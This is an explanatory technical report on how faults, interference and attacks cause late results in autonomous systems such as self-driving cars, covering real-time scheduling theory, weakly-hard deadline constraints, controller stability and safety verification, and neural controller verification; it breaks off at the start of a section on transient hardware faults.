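# Timing Disturbances from Faults, Interference and Attacks in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems

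## How faults, interference and attacks turn into late answers

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot, senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. Its computers have to produce correct results on time, because the surroundings keep changing while they work. A brake command that arrives half a second too late will not prevent a collision, even if it was computed correctly.

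A *timing disturbance* is any event that makes a result late, irregular or absent. Its causes are transient faults, interference and attacks. A *transient fault* is a temporary hardware error, such as a flipped bit, that leaves no permanent damage. *Interference* is unintended slowing or loss caused by other programs, heat, power limits or radio noise. Attacks are deliberate and include the *latency attack*, which is meant to make a computation take longer or use more resources. Different research communities formed around these causes, and Bulusu (2025) found the field still fragmented in *SoK*, a survey of two decades of work on autonomous systems. But the causes often look the same from the steering system, which has not received a value when it should have.

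Many of these machines are also *learning-enabled*, meaning that at least one component, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, got its behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such components make timing harder to predict.

### One cycle of a self-driving car

A self-driving car repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensors record the scene. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects and lanes, while localization software works out where the car is. A planner picks a path, a controller converts the path into steering and braking commands, and the actuators carry them out.

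In one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, one timer starts perception every 100 ms, another starts control every 30 ms, and localization has a deadline of 20 ms (Yano and Azumi, 2026, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*).

In real-time computing, perception is called a *task*, a piece of work that the computer repeats. Each execution, such as processing one camera frame, is a *job*. The *period* is the interval between the starts of successive jobs, here 100 ms, and the *deadline* is the latest acceptable time for a job to finish. Suppose the perception deadline is also 100 ms after the job's *release*, the moment it becomes ready to run. If a job waits 15 ms for the graphics processor and then computes for 60 ms, its *response time*, which includes the waiting, is 75 ms, and its *slack*, the time left before the deadline,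 is 25 ms. If the next job waits 50 ms and computes for 70 ms, its response time is 120 ms and its slack is −20 ms, so it misses its deadline. This variation in timing from one job to the next is called *jitter*.

*Data age* is the time since a sensor took the measurement on which a result is based. It can grow large even when every job meets its deadline. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, commonly scans 10 to 20 times a second, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). If it scans 10 times a second and a scan arrives just after the perception timer has fired, that scan waits almost 100 ms for the next tick. Perception may then use its full 100 ms, the result may just miss a control tick and wait another 30 ms, and the control job may take 30 ms. The command then leaves about 260 ms after the scan, plus planning time, although no job has missed a deadline.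 This is why Yano and Azumi treat correct timing as a property of the whole path from sensor to actuator.

A fault can also make a system record the wrong age for its data. NASA reported that on the sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, in May 2021, the camera pipeline lost a single image, and every later navigation image carried an inaccurate timestamp. From then on, the navigation software corrected the helicopter's course using the wrong time for each image.

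People who quote a model's speed usually mean inference time, the time the neural network itself takes, which can greatly understate the delay from sensor to output. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of a large driving model, DriveVA, on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Inference alone met the deadline, but the median time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds, and every plan was late. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms from camera to motor on a model car with a Wi-Fi link, of which inference took 2.5 ms. The slow tail reached 308 ms, and a faster neural network would have barely reduced it.

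### What 400 ms costs at 20 m/s

If a disturbance adds 400 ms to the path from sensor to brake, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels a further 20 × 0.4 = 8 m before its brakes respond to what the sensor detected.

Suppose that a car travelling at 20 m/s must stop for a stationary obstacle, and that with its usual delay it would stop just short. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. An extra 400 ms of delay makes braking begin 8 m late, so only 17 m remain, and the car reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 17) ≈ 11 m/s, or about 41 km/h. A planner can allow for a constant delay by keeping more distance, so the danger comes from extra delay that occurs without warning.

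Simulations show the same effect on complete driving systems, but the delay at which it appears varies. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars completed 92 to 100% of their routes with up to 100 ms of injected delay. Problems began near 150 ms, and at 200 ms the completion rate was between 0 and 8%. The system in *SWIFT* (2026) declined more gradually, with a driving score of 75.6 at 100 ms, 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at 1,000 ms. In the *SWIFT* experiment, the delay also set how often the planner made a decision, so at 1,000 ms the car was acting on second-old images and deciding only once a second. The scores can't separate the effect of old images from that of infrequent decisions. Tolerance presumably depends on speed, route and controller, and neither study gives a limit that can be applied to other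 vehicles.

### Wrong values and late values

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) distinguishes content failures, in which the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it arrives too early or too late. The field still uses this distinction. A system may also halt, or fall silent and deliver nothing, which for a waiting controller is equivalent to an infinite delay. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal et al., 2019) calls a missed deadline a "soft failure", as opposed to a crash or a hang, though the term fits a website better than a car.

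Correcting a wrong value can make it late. When a computer detects an error, it has to repeat the calculation, request the message again, restart a program or at least write a report, and the original schedule may not allow time for this. In *CREATE*, a study of robots and other agents run by large models, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) make this objection to one common method of checking matrix calculations. The method adds little overhead until it finds an error, but the recomputation may then break the real-time limit.

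Recovery times vary widely. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural-network accelerator for satellites in which recovering from one detected error lengthened a small calculation by 5.86% and a larger one by 0.48%, which most schedules could absorb. Gottscho, Shoaib and colleagues found much longer delays when they injected memory errors into a cloud server for *Measuring the Impact of Memory Errors on Application Performance* (2016). The memory hardware corrected each flipped bit with no measurable slowdown when reporting was switched off, so the delays came from reporting the errors. When the operating system logged an error, one processor core paused for 775 µs. When the firmware logged it, which tells the operator exactly which memory chip is failing, every program on the machine stopped for 133 ms.

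That is longer than Autoware's whole perception period, though the figure does not transfer directly to a car's computer, which may report errors differently from a cloud server. *Optimizing Interrupt Handling Performance for Memory Failures in Large Scale Data Centers* (Dixit, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also reports stalls of hundreds of milliseconds on Facebook's production machines. On servers with bursts of corrected errors, a third of the requests to one service timed out, even though the data in memory was correct.

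In circuit design, a "timing error" occurs when a signal fails to settle before the next clock tick and the circuit stores a wrong bit. Lowering the supply voltage to save energy can cause this by slowing the signals. The result arrives on schedule but is wrong, so this report treats the error as a transient value fault rather than a late answer. The error occurs on a scale of about a nanosecond, whereas a late perception job involves tens of milliseconds. It can cause lateness indirectly, if the system spends time detecting it and recomputing, or if the wrong values lead the machine to take wrong actions that delay its task. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, bit errors made a game-playing agent fail more often and take more steps to finish its tasks.

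### Three sources, three resources

Disturbances can affect computation, communication or storage, and interference can affect all three. *Know the Unknowns* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the standard neural-network frameworks ran their work in sequence without priorities, so one network could make another's response time unpredictably long. It also listed radio interference, and jamming and flooding by attackers, as causes of failed wireless messages. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers high-speed autonomous driving, warns that logging all data uses so much of the hardware that it may disturb the driving software.

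The table gives one example for each combination of source and resource. *Non-maximum suppression*, in the lower left cell, is the step in many object detectors that removes duplicate boxes around the same object.

| | Computation | Communication | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | An accelerator detects an arithmetic error and runs its recovery routine. The calculation takes 0.48–5.86% longer (*Safe-NEureka*). | Noise corrupts a data packet and the sender transmits it again. The message is late and uses bandwidth twice (Dixit and colleagues). | Memory hardware corrects a flipped bit and firmware reports it. All programs stop for 133 ms (Gottscho and colleagues). |
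| Interference | Two neural networks share one graphics processor. One waits for the other and its response time grows (Zhu and colleagues). | Radio noise disrupts a wireless link. Messages go missing for a while (Zhu and colleagues). | Data logging takes up hardware resources. Driving tasks may run late (*Approaching Current Challenges*). |
| Attack | A crafted image multiplies the candidate boxes in a detector. Non-maximum suppression takes longer. | An attacker floods or jams the network. Messages arrive late or never (Zhu and colleagues). | Rapid, repeated memory accesses ("row hammer") flip bits in a model's stored weights. Reloading clean weights holds up perception. |

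Of these disturbances, the row-hammer attack causes late answers least directly. Zhu and colleagues discuss it because it makes a network misread a traffic light, which is an error in value. A delay follows only if the car detects the damage and repairs it.

Other authors divide these categories differently. Bagchi and colleagues count competition for shared resources among natural failures and put unexpected inputs in a separate class. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same failure of perception. Timing the perception task could not distinguish the categories either. They are still worth separating because their likelihoods are not equally easy to estimate. An engineer can estimate how often random faults occur and multiply that rate by their severity. Interference is harder to estimate because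 it tends to cluster when the machine is busy. An attacker can choose the worst moment repeatedly, so an average measured without attacks is a poor guide to how often they will cause failures.

Serious delays can occur without a broken part or an attack. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis met thousands of dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Although each request was reasonable by itself, so many arrived at once that a backlog formed at the shared service that handled them. In *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that the slow responses had added to congestion in some cases.

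### Where engineers can intervene

Engineers can deal with a disturbance in the hardware, the operating system, the application software, the learned model or the control function. If a memory error occurs, for example, the hardware corrects the bit. The operating system and firmware determine whether the report stops one core or all of them. They also determine whether a job that has run past its deadline is aborted, or finishes and the next one is skipped. In the application software, a designer can choose longer periods or keep critical tasks off a processor that other tasks use heavily. At the model layer, the car might switch to a smaller network until it has caught up.

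The control function is the last of these layers, and it can keep working for a while without a fresh result. *Beyond Planning* (2026) offers some evidence of this from a simulated car, in which perception took about 16 ms of each 50 ms cycle and a small, fast control path took under 0.5 ms. When the experimenters slowed perception to five results a second and held each command until the next result, driving performance collapsed. When the fast path updated the command between results, the driving score hardly changed.

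Authors divide the layers to suit their problem. Xie and colleagues use circuit, model and application layers, while Zhu and colleagues propose a cross-layer framework of control function, software and operating system. Feng and colleagues add the cloud services behind a fleet. The choice of scheme matters less than the dependence between layers, because a guarantee at one layer usually depends on an assumption about another. Bulusu gives the example of a controller proved stable at one sampling rate, whose proof no longer holds if the operating system delivers a slower rate unnoticed. Yano and Azumi, in a survey of driving software as of mid-2026, found many methods that improve timing at a single layer, but no combination that yet guarantees the safety of the whole system.

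### Why learned components are hard to schedule

Classical real-time theory relies on a *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a job runs when nothing interrupts it. Engineers can find a usable bound for a short control routine. This is harder for neural networks because they are large and run on graphics processors or other accelerators that several programs share, where caches, memory traffic and temperature affect the speed.

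Some detectors take longer on some inputs than on others. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, compared street scenes from cities, residential areas and open roads. YOLOv3, which processes the whole image in one pass, took about the same time on all of them. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then examines each one. A crowded street produces more proposals and so more work, so the detector tends to be slowest where there are the most objects to hit. The running time of LiDAR detectors can vary for a similar reason, because the number of active points changes with traffic and weather (*All You Need for Object Detection*).

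Execution time varied even with a fixed input. Liu and colleagues ran seven perception networks repeatedly on the same input, and for four of them the slowest run took over 100 ms longer than the fastest. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 ms, with a spread of 282 ms. Hardware has become faster since these 2022 measurements, but models have also grown, as DriveVA's time of 1.5 seconds shows. Yano and Azumi still list variable execution time as an open problem.

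LaneNet's longest observed run took about 340 ms, but more than 95% of its runs finished within 160 ms. A designer who sets the deadline by the longest observed run reserves about 180 ms that most jobs never use, and a later run may still take longer. A shorter deadline frees that time, but a few jobs will miss it. The designer then has to specify how many missed deadlines the car can tolerate, for instance with an (m,K) constraint, which allows at most m misses in any K consecutive jobs.

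## From hard deadlines to bounded misses, 1973 onwards

Early real-time scheduling theory did not allow for (m,K) constraints, because it treated any missed deadline as a design failure. The theory dates from 1973, when Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, studied several control tasks sharing one processor, such as pointing an antenna at a moving spacecraft. They classed such tasks as "hard-real-time", meaning that the computer must finish every job within a fixed time. For "soft-real-time" tasks, it was enough to know the statistical distribution of response times.

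### Checking that every job finishes on time

Liu and Layland made the problem tractable with a few assumptions. Each task repeats at a constant period, each job must finish before the task's next job becomes ready, and no task waits for another. Every job of a task takes the same processor time, which can be taken as the longest that any of its jobs needs. The execution time C and the period T then describe a task completely. When a more urgent task has a job ready, it immediately interrupts any less urgent task that is running.

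Under these assumptions, a job's response time is longest when the job becomes ready at the same moment as a job of every more urgent task. Liu and Layland called this moment the critical instant. An engineer therefore has to check only the timeline that starts at the critical instant, because if all the tasks meet their deadlines there, they always will.

Priority order also matters. Suppose one task needs 1 ms every 2 ms and another needs 1 ms every 5 ms. If the more frequent task goes first, the other task's jobs could grow to 2 ms and still meet their deadlines. If the order is reversed, neither task can grow without causing a missed deadline. Liu and Layland's rule, *rate-monotonic* priority, puts the task with the shortest period first. They proved that if any fixed priority order meets all the deadlines, this one does too.

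They also derived a quick test of whether a set of tasks will meet its deadlines. Adding up C/T for all the tasks gives the fraction of the processor's time that they use. With n tasks, rate-monotonic priorities meet every deadline if this fraction is at most n(2^(1/n) − 1), which is 0.83 for two tasks, 0.78 for three and about 0.69 for a large number. Some sets of tasks that fail this test still meet every deadline. A scheduler that always runs the job with the nearest deadline can use all of the processor's time without missing a deadline, but a task's priority then changes from one job to the next.

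*Response-time analysis* gives an exact answer for fixed priorities. Joseph and Pandya (1986), in *Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System*, published an early version, and Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, put it in a form that is easy to extend. A task's worst response time R is its own execution time plus the time it loses to interruptions. During an interval of length R, a more urgent task j becomes ready ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up, and takes Cⱼ each time. This gives

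R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

where the sum covers all the more urgent tasks. R appears on both sides because a longer response leaves room for more interruptions, which lengthen it further. The way to solve the equation is to put a low guess into the right-hand side, compute a new R, and repeat until R stops changing.

Take three tasks with execution times and periods, in ms, of (2,10), (5,20) and (6,25), in order of priority. For the third task, the equation is

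R = 6 + ⌈R/10⌉ × 2 + ⌈R/20⌉ × 5

A first guess of 6 ms, the task's own execution time, gives 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 ms. The first task becomes ready twice within 13 ms, so the next value is 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 ms. Neither of the other tasks becomes ready again before 15 ms, so the answer is 15 ms. On the timeline, the job waits 7 ms, runs for 3 ms, pauses for 2 ms while the first task runs, and finishes its last 3 ms of work at 15 ms. Its deadline is at 25 ms, so its slack is 10 ms.

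That slack gives less protection than it seems to, because a little extra work can delay a job by much more than the time the work takes. If the third job needed 11 ms of processor time, it would finish at 20 ms, just as both other tasks became ready again. If it needed 12 ms, perhaps because the computer had detected a fault and repeated the calculation, both tasks would interrupt it once more. It would then finish 8 ms later, at 28 ms, and miss its deadline by 3 ms.

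Audsley and colleagues also added terms for delays that Liu and Layland had assumed would not occur. One covers the time a job waits for a less urgent task to release a shared resource, such as a block of memory. Another covers jobs that start late, for example because they are waiting for a message. In one of their examples, an urgent task needs 3 time units in every 12, and a less urgent task needs 6 and has a deadline of 10. If the urgent task always starts promptly, the less urgent one finishes within 9 units. If waiting for a network message can delay the urgent task's start by up to 4 units, two of its jobs may start only 8 units apart and both interrupt the same job of the less urgent task. That job then takes 12 units and misses its deadline, even though it does not use the network.

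### What it costs to meet every deadline

When software met every deadline, control engineers and software engineers could work separately. Control engineers could design a steering or braking controller, and prove it stable, as if it ran at perfectly regular intervals. Software engineers had to provide those intervals but did not need to know what the controller did with them. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, credit the hard-deadline assumption with this separation, but argue that it is getting harder to maintain as software and processors become more complex.

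One drawback is that a designer who relies on the quick test for a large number of tasks leaves about 31% of the processor unused. The larger drawback usually comes from the execution times used in the analysis. Suppose that the third task above normally needs 6 ms and very rarely needs 12 ms. A design that forbids misses has to reserve 12 ms for every job, and the three tasks then no longer fit. The designer can buy a faster processor or lengthen the third task's period to at least 28 ms, but a longer period makes the controller respond more slowly all the time to avoid an event that hardly ever happens. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, give this as a reason to study controllers that can tolerate a miss.

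Even the budget is uncertain for a neural network whose running time varies as much as LaneNet's. Xu and colleagues observe that industry often deals with this by measuring execution times and adding a safety margin, such as a 50% buffer on processor use, without knowing where safe behaviour ends. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether the margin is wasteful or too small.

### Counting misses

In 1995, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan proposed (m,k)-firm deadlines, which require a task to meet at least m deadlines out of any k consecutive ones. In *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (2001), Bernat, Burns and Llamosí developed this into a general theory and argued that most hard real-time systems could miss some deadlines, "provided that it happens in ...". Unlike most soft real-time systems, a *weakly-hard* system limits how its missed deadlines can cluster, so an engineer can still prove properties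 of its worst-case behaviour.

Hamdaoui and Ramanathan count deadlines met, whereas an (m,K) constraint as defined earlier counts misses. Subtracting the first number from the second converts between the two. A (3,4)-firm task meets at least three deadlines in any four, so it misses at most one and is a (1,4) task when counting misses. The literature still uses both conventions. Xu and colleagues count deadlines met, as do Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues (2019) in *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control*, while Zhu and colleagues count misses. A reader who confuses the conventions will take (9,10) to mean that a task may miss nine deadlines in ten when it must meet nine.

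Some constraints limit only consecutive misses, and these can still allow a task to miss most of its deadlines. A task that may miss at most two deadlines in a row can repeatedly miss two and meet one, so it misses two thirds of its deadlines in the long run. A (2,10) constraint also prevents three misses in a row, but it allows only a fifth of the deadlines to be missed in the long run.

Bernat and colleagues also worked out when one constraint is harder to satisfy than another. For example, every pattern that satisfies (1,4) also satisfies (1,3), because misses at least four jobs apart are also at least three jobs apart. A controller proven safe with one miss in three is therefore also safe with one miss in four.

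### What a missed update does to a controller

Whether a controller can tolerate a given pattern of missed deadlines depends on what the machine does in the meantime. Control engineers describe the machine at each moment by its *state*, a list of numbers such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane and its heading angle. The list can also include the command the actuators are carrying out and any values the controller stores. In a linear system, one period of operation multiplies this list by a fixed matrix.

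Vreman and colleagues use one matrix for a period in which the controller meets its deadline and another for a period in which it misses. After a miss, the car keeps moving, but the controller's memory does not change and the actuators receive no new command. The computer's timing determines when the system switches between the two matrices.

The effect of a missed update depends on whether the actuators hold the last command or apply zero. In a steady bend, holding the last steering angle keeps the car roughly in its lane, while applying zero would straighten the wheels and send it towards the edge. But if the last command was a sharp correction, holding it makes the car overshoot.

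It also depends on what happens to the late job. Under the *kill* strategy, the operating system discards it and starts the next one on time with fresh measurements. Under *skip-next*, the late job continues into the next period and the system skips the job due to start then. This preserves the work already done, but the resulting command is based on an old measurement. Vreman and colleagues therefore add a third matrix for skip-next to describe the period in which the late result arrives, and extra state entries to store the old measurement.

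### When the errors die out

A controller is *stable* if the state returns towards its target after a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, the distance from the target. Suppose each met deadline multiplies this distance by 0.5 and each missed deadline by 1.2.

Under a (3,4) constraint, the worst repeating pattern has three misses and one met deadline. Over four jobs it multiplies the error by 1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.864, so the error shrinks and the system is stable. Under (4,5), the worst pattern has four misses and one met deadline, which multiplies the error by 1.2⁴ × 0.5 = 1.037. The error grows by almost 4% every five jobs and doubles in about a hundred, so the system is unstable. The boundary between stability and instability is a long-run miss rate of about 79%.

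That surprisingly high rate follows from the numbers chosen, since a met deadline removes half the error and a miss adds only a fifth. In a machine that diverges quickly without control, such as a rocket balancing on its exhaust, each miss would multiply the error by a much larger factor, so the machine could tolerate far fewer misses.

Gaukler and colleagues use this kind of calculation for larger systems as well. They replace the state with an upper bound on its size, then find one growth factor for met deadlines and one for misses. If the combined factor is below 1, the original system is stable. The method takes little computation, and its result depends only on the proportion of misses, so it is the same for one miss in two as for two misses in four.

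With more than one state variable, the real system may not behave that way, because the order of the updates matters. Gaukler and colleagues construct an example with three variables. Each miss copies the first variable into the second, multiplied by 1,000. Meeting the next deadline erases this value before it does any harm. A second consecutive miss moves the value into the third variable, and the next met deadline feeds half of it back into the first. The system is stable under (1,2), which prevents consecutive misses. Under (2,4), repeating two misses followed by two met deadlines multiplies the state by more than 250 every four jobs, although the proportion of misses is the same. The example is deliberately extreme, but it rules out any general test based on the miss rate alone.

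An exact test therefore has to consider the sequences themselves. For every sequence of k updates that the constraint allows, the test multiplies the corresponding matrices in order. It then finds the product that can enlarge the state most. The k-th root of this enlargement is the worst average growth per job. As k increases, it approaches a limit called the *joint spectral radius*. If the limit is below 1, the error dies out under every permitted sequence. For the single-number example, the limit is 0.864^(1/4), or about 0.96, under (3,4).

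For matrices, a computer can usually find only lower and upper bounds on this limit. An upper bound below 1 proves stability and a lower bound above 1 disproves it, but the test is inconclusive if 1 lies between them. Vreman and colleagues ran the test on a typical industrial process with three state variables and a standard controller that updates every 0.5 s. They tried kill and skip-next, each with the actuators either holding the last command or applying zero.

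With at most one miss in three, they proved the system stable in all four combinations, with upper bounds between 0.971 and 0.995. With one miss in two, they could prove it only for skip-next. With two misses in five, they could prove it only for skip-next with a zero command, with an upper bound of 0.999. With two misses in three, every combination remained undecided. None of these failed proofs shows the system is unstable, because all the lower bounds were below 1.

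The results also give no general rule for choosing between holding and zero, so an engineer has to test the combination that the machine will use. Under skip-next with one miss in two, the bounds were tight enough to show that errors shrank faster with zero, by about 8% per job in the worst case, compared with about 4% for holding. Under kill, the bounds suggest that holding is better, but they overlap too much to be conclusive.

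The test can handle fairly large linear systems. *SparseJSR* (2020), which introduced the software that produced the upper bounds, applied the test to randomly generated control systems with 20 to 110 state variables and up to four consecutive misses. The software exploits the many zeros in the matrices. In the experiments by Vreman and colleagues, this shortcut was up to 78 times as fast as the full calculation but sometimes gave a looser bound. For two misses in five under skip-next with zero, it gave 1.005 instead of 0.999, which is too high to prove stability.

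### When stability is not enough

Xu and colleagues object to relying on stability alone, because stability concerns only where a system ends up. A stable car may still leave its lane and collide with something before it returns to the centre.

In the single-number example, suppose the state starts at 1 and must stay below 1.5. Two misses in a row take it to 1.44, which is within the limit. A third takes it to 1.728, so the (3,4) system is unsafe even though it is stable.

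| Constraint | Growth over the worst K jobs | Highest value from a start at 1 | Stable? | Stays below 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3) | 1.2² × 0.5 = 0.72 | 1.44 | Yes | Yes |
| (3,4) | 1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.864 | 1.728 | Yes | No |
| (4,5) | 1.2⁴ × 0.5 = 1.037 | No limit | No | No |

Of these constraints, only (2,3) is safe, and only because the state starts at 1. If it started at 1.1, two misses would take it to 1.58. A safety proof therefore has to specify a set of starting states as well as a constraint. Xu and colleagues also point out that a miss during a sharp manoeuvre can have a much larger effect than one on a straight road, so the number of misses alone does not measure the danger.

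Gaukler and colleagues give a simple formula for a safe range of starting values, which shrinks as the permitted number of misses grows. The formula is very cautious. For the (2,3) example, it guarantees safety only for starting values up to 0.26, while direct calculation shows that anything below about 1.04 is safe. Direct calculation is easy here because the state is a single number, so the formula's caution does not matter. For a real machine, the formula may be the only practical option at run time.

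Xu and colleagues instead measure how far the machine can deviate from the path it would have taken had it missed no deadlines. They calculate this for a limited time after a disturbance, because covering every possible future is intractable. The result is a distance, so an engineer can compare it directly with the width of a lane, but the guarantee covers only the period analysed.

### Safe starting sets for nonlinear systems

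Most real machines are nonlinear, so a single pair of matrices cannot describe their motion. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that can still find starting states from which such a system stays safe forever. The tool assumes that the computer kills late jobs and that the actuators apply zero after a miss.

The proof needs a set of starting states with two properties. The first is *local safety*, which means that no permitted pattern of misses takes the system out of the safe region during the next K jobs. The second is that the system is back in the starting set after those K jobs. The same argument then applies to each following block of K jobs, so a calculation over K jobs guarantees safety for unlimited time.

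The argument is slightly stricter than the constraint requires. Under (2,5), for example, it allows for two misses at the end of one group of five jobs and two more at the start of the next. The real task could never miss four deadlines in a row, because any five consecutive jobs can include at most two misses. The proof is still valid, but it may reject some starting states that are safe.

SAW finds the set by dividing the safe region into small cells. For each cell, it calculates where the system could be one period later, once for a met deadline and once for a miss. It does this with an existing program, Flow*, which computes a region certain to contain every possible outcome, though the region may also contain some impossible ones. SAW records the results as a graph with an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might reach from it. If an update could take the system from a cell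 to outside the safe region, SAW marks that update as unsafe.

It then works backwards through K steps, counting the misses used so far, and discards the cells from which a permitted pattern leads out of the safe region. This establishes local safety. Next it removes every cell that could lead, after K steps, to a discarded one, and repeats this until no more can be removed. The remaining cells have both properties. In one example with two state variables and a period of 0.2 s, 1,908 cells passed the first check and 1,622 of those passed the second.

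An earlier method by members of the same group reduced the state to a single number, much as Gaukler and colleagues do. It required the rate at which errors shrink when the controller never misses a deadline and the rate at which they can grow when it does. On the four benchmarks from that work, the earlier method found no safe set for three and too small a set for the fourth. SAW verified all four, plus two other systems whose required growth rates did not exist or were unknown.

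The method's drawback is computing time. The six benchmarks had one or two state variables and took between 4.7 and 751 seconds on a desktop computer. The slowest had two variables, a cubic term in its equations and a (2,15) constraint. Coarser cells would reduce the time but can make the proof fail. One benchmark passed with 100 divisions per variable and failed with 15. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 50 divisions each, two variables need 2,500 cells and six need more than 15 billion, so the method can't simply be scaled up to a whole vehicle.

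### Neural controllers under missed deadlines

The control laws in SAW's benchmarks are short formulas such as u = −2x. A neural controller may combine thousands of such terms, and calculating all the commands it could issue from a range of states is hard even when every deadline is met. Most research has addressed that problem first.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) were among the first to verify a neural controller together with the machine it controls. The sigmoid function, a common building block of neural networks, is the solution of a simple differential equation, so they could rewrite the network as equations of the same kind as the machine's and pass both to existing tools, including Flow*. They proved that one network would drive an underpowered car up a hill, and that another would fly a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. The calculation time grew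 in proportion to the number of layers, while that of the alternative they tested grew exponentially.

The role of timing is clearer in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), which studies a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original system chose its advice from tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers, so 45 small neural networks totalling about 3 MB replace them. Once a second, the output of one network determines whether the aircraft continues or turns left or right, weakly or strongly. The aim is to prove that another aircraft never comes within 500 feet.

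Their model gives the network time to compute, because each command takes effect one period after the measurement. But it assumes that the network always finishes within that one-second period. In their scenario, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the sensors detect the other aircraft at 8,000 feet. In a head-on approach, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second and falls to 500 feet in less than six seconds. One missed update would use up more than a sixth of that time. A proof that assumes punctual updates can't show whether the aircraft would still avoid each other after a missed update.

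Recent tools are better at calculating what a network can do, but they generally model time in the same way. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. It calculates a region containing every command the network could issue from the current range of states, then calculates where the machine could go while the command is held fixed for one control interval, before the network issues a new one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains how to certify that neural controllers are stable and safe, and how to train a controller and its proof together so that the proof is easier to find. For a wider survey, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) refers readers to the reports of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools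 that has a category for neural controllers.

Other work from 2025 deals with timing directly, but not as an (m,K) constraint. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) verifies the safety of neural controllers under a time delay and uncertain model parameters. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) concerns the stability of neural controllers that take measurements at irregular intervals.

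Results of this kind can cover missed deadlines in some cases. If the system kills late jobs and holds the last command, a controller that misses two deadlines in a row behaves like one that waited three periods between measurements. A proof that covers every sequence of intervals up to three periods long therefore also covers a (2,10) constraint. This test is stricter than necessary, though, because it allows the longest interval to occur every time. In effect it requires stability under (2,3), so some controllers that could tolerate two misses in ten will fail it.

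A proof for a delay works in a similar way if it allows the delay to vary. When a command is held through two misses, it grows steadily older until a new command arrives and the age drops back. A proof for a constant delay does not cover this pattern, even if the constant is as long as the worst case. Neither approach applies if the actuators switch to zero after a miss, because they are then applying a different command rather than an old one.

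Proofs that a neural controller remains safe under an (m,K) constraint itself are still hard to find in late 2026, though they seem possible in principle. SAW needs only a region of possible outcomes for a met deadline and another for a miss. A neural verification tool could supply the first, and the second can be computed without the network if the actuators apply zero after a miss. If they hold the last command instead, that command becomes part of the state, which adds at least one more variable to divide into cells.

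The difficulty is more likely to be scale. Tools that follow a range of states forward in time, without a grid, would have to branch at every possible miss. A (2,10) constraint allows 56 patterns over ten jobs, and (4,20) allows 6,196 over twenty. The calculated regions also tend to grow at each step, because they include outcomes that can't happen, and a missed update removes the correction that would have shrunk them. After a few misses, the region may overlap an obstacle that the machine would never reach.

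Xu and colleagues take a different approach to learning-enabled systems, in which the neural network estimates the state and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. They describe controllers that combine a fast, less accurate network on the machine with a slower, more accurate one in the cloud. Dividing the work between network and controller in this way suits many vehicles, where the learned part is mainly perception. It still requires a limit on how wrong the network's estimates can be, which is hard to justify for a camera in unfamiliar weather.

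Existing proofs are therefore strongest for the simplest systems. Proofs that allow for missed deadlines handle linear systems with about a hundred variables, but the nonlinear systems that SAW verified have only one or two. The aircraft study covers a neural controller and a state of five variables, two of them constant speeds, but no missed deadlines. A driving model such as DriveVA takes whole camera frames as input, and no equations describe exactly how the next frame depends on the model's last command.

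## Transient hardware faults and the time recovery takes

When a transient fault makes a result late, most of the delay usually comes from detecting the error and recovering from it.

### How bits flip

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, some of which reach the ground. A neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release charged particles. These can flip a bit in a memory cell or in a register, which holds a value the processor is using. In the logic circuits that do the arithmetic, their charge causes a short voltage pulse, which does harm only if a register captures it at a clock tick.

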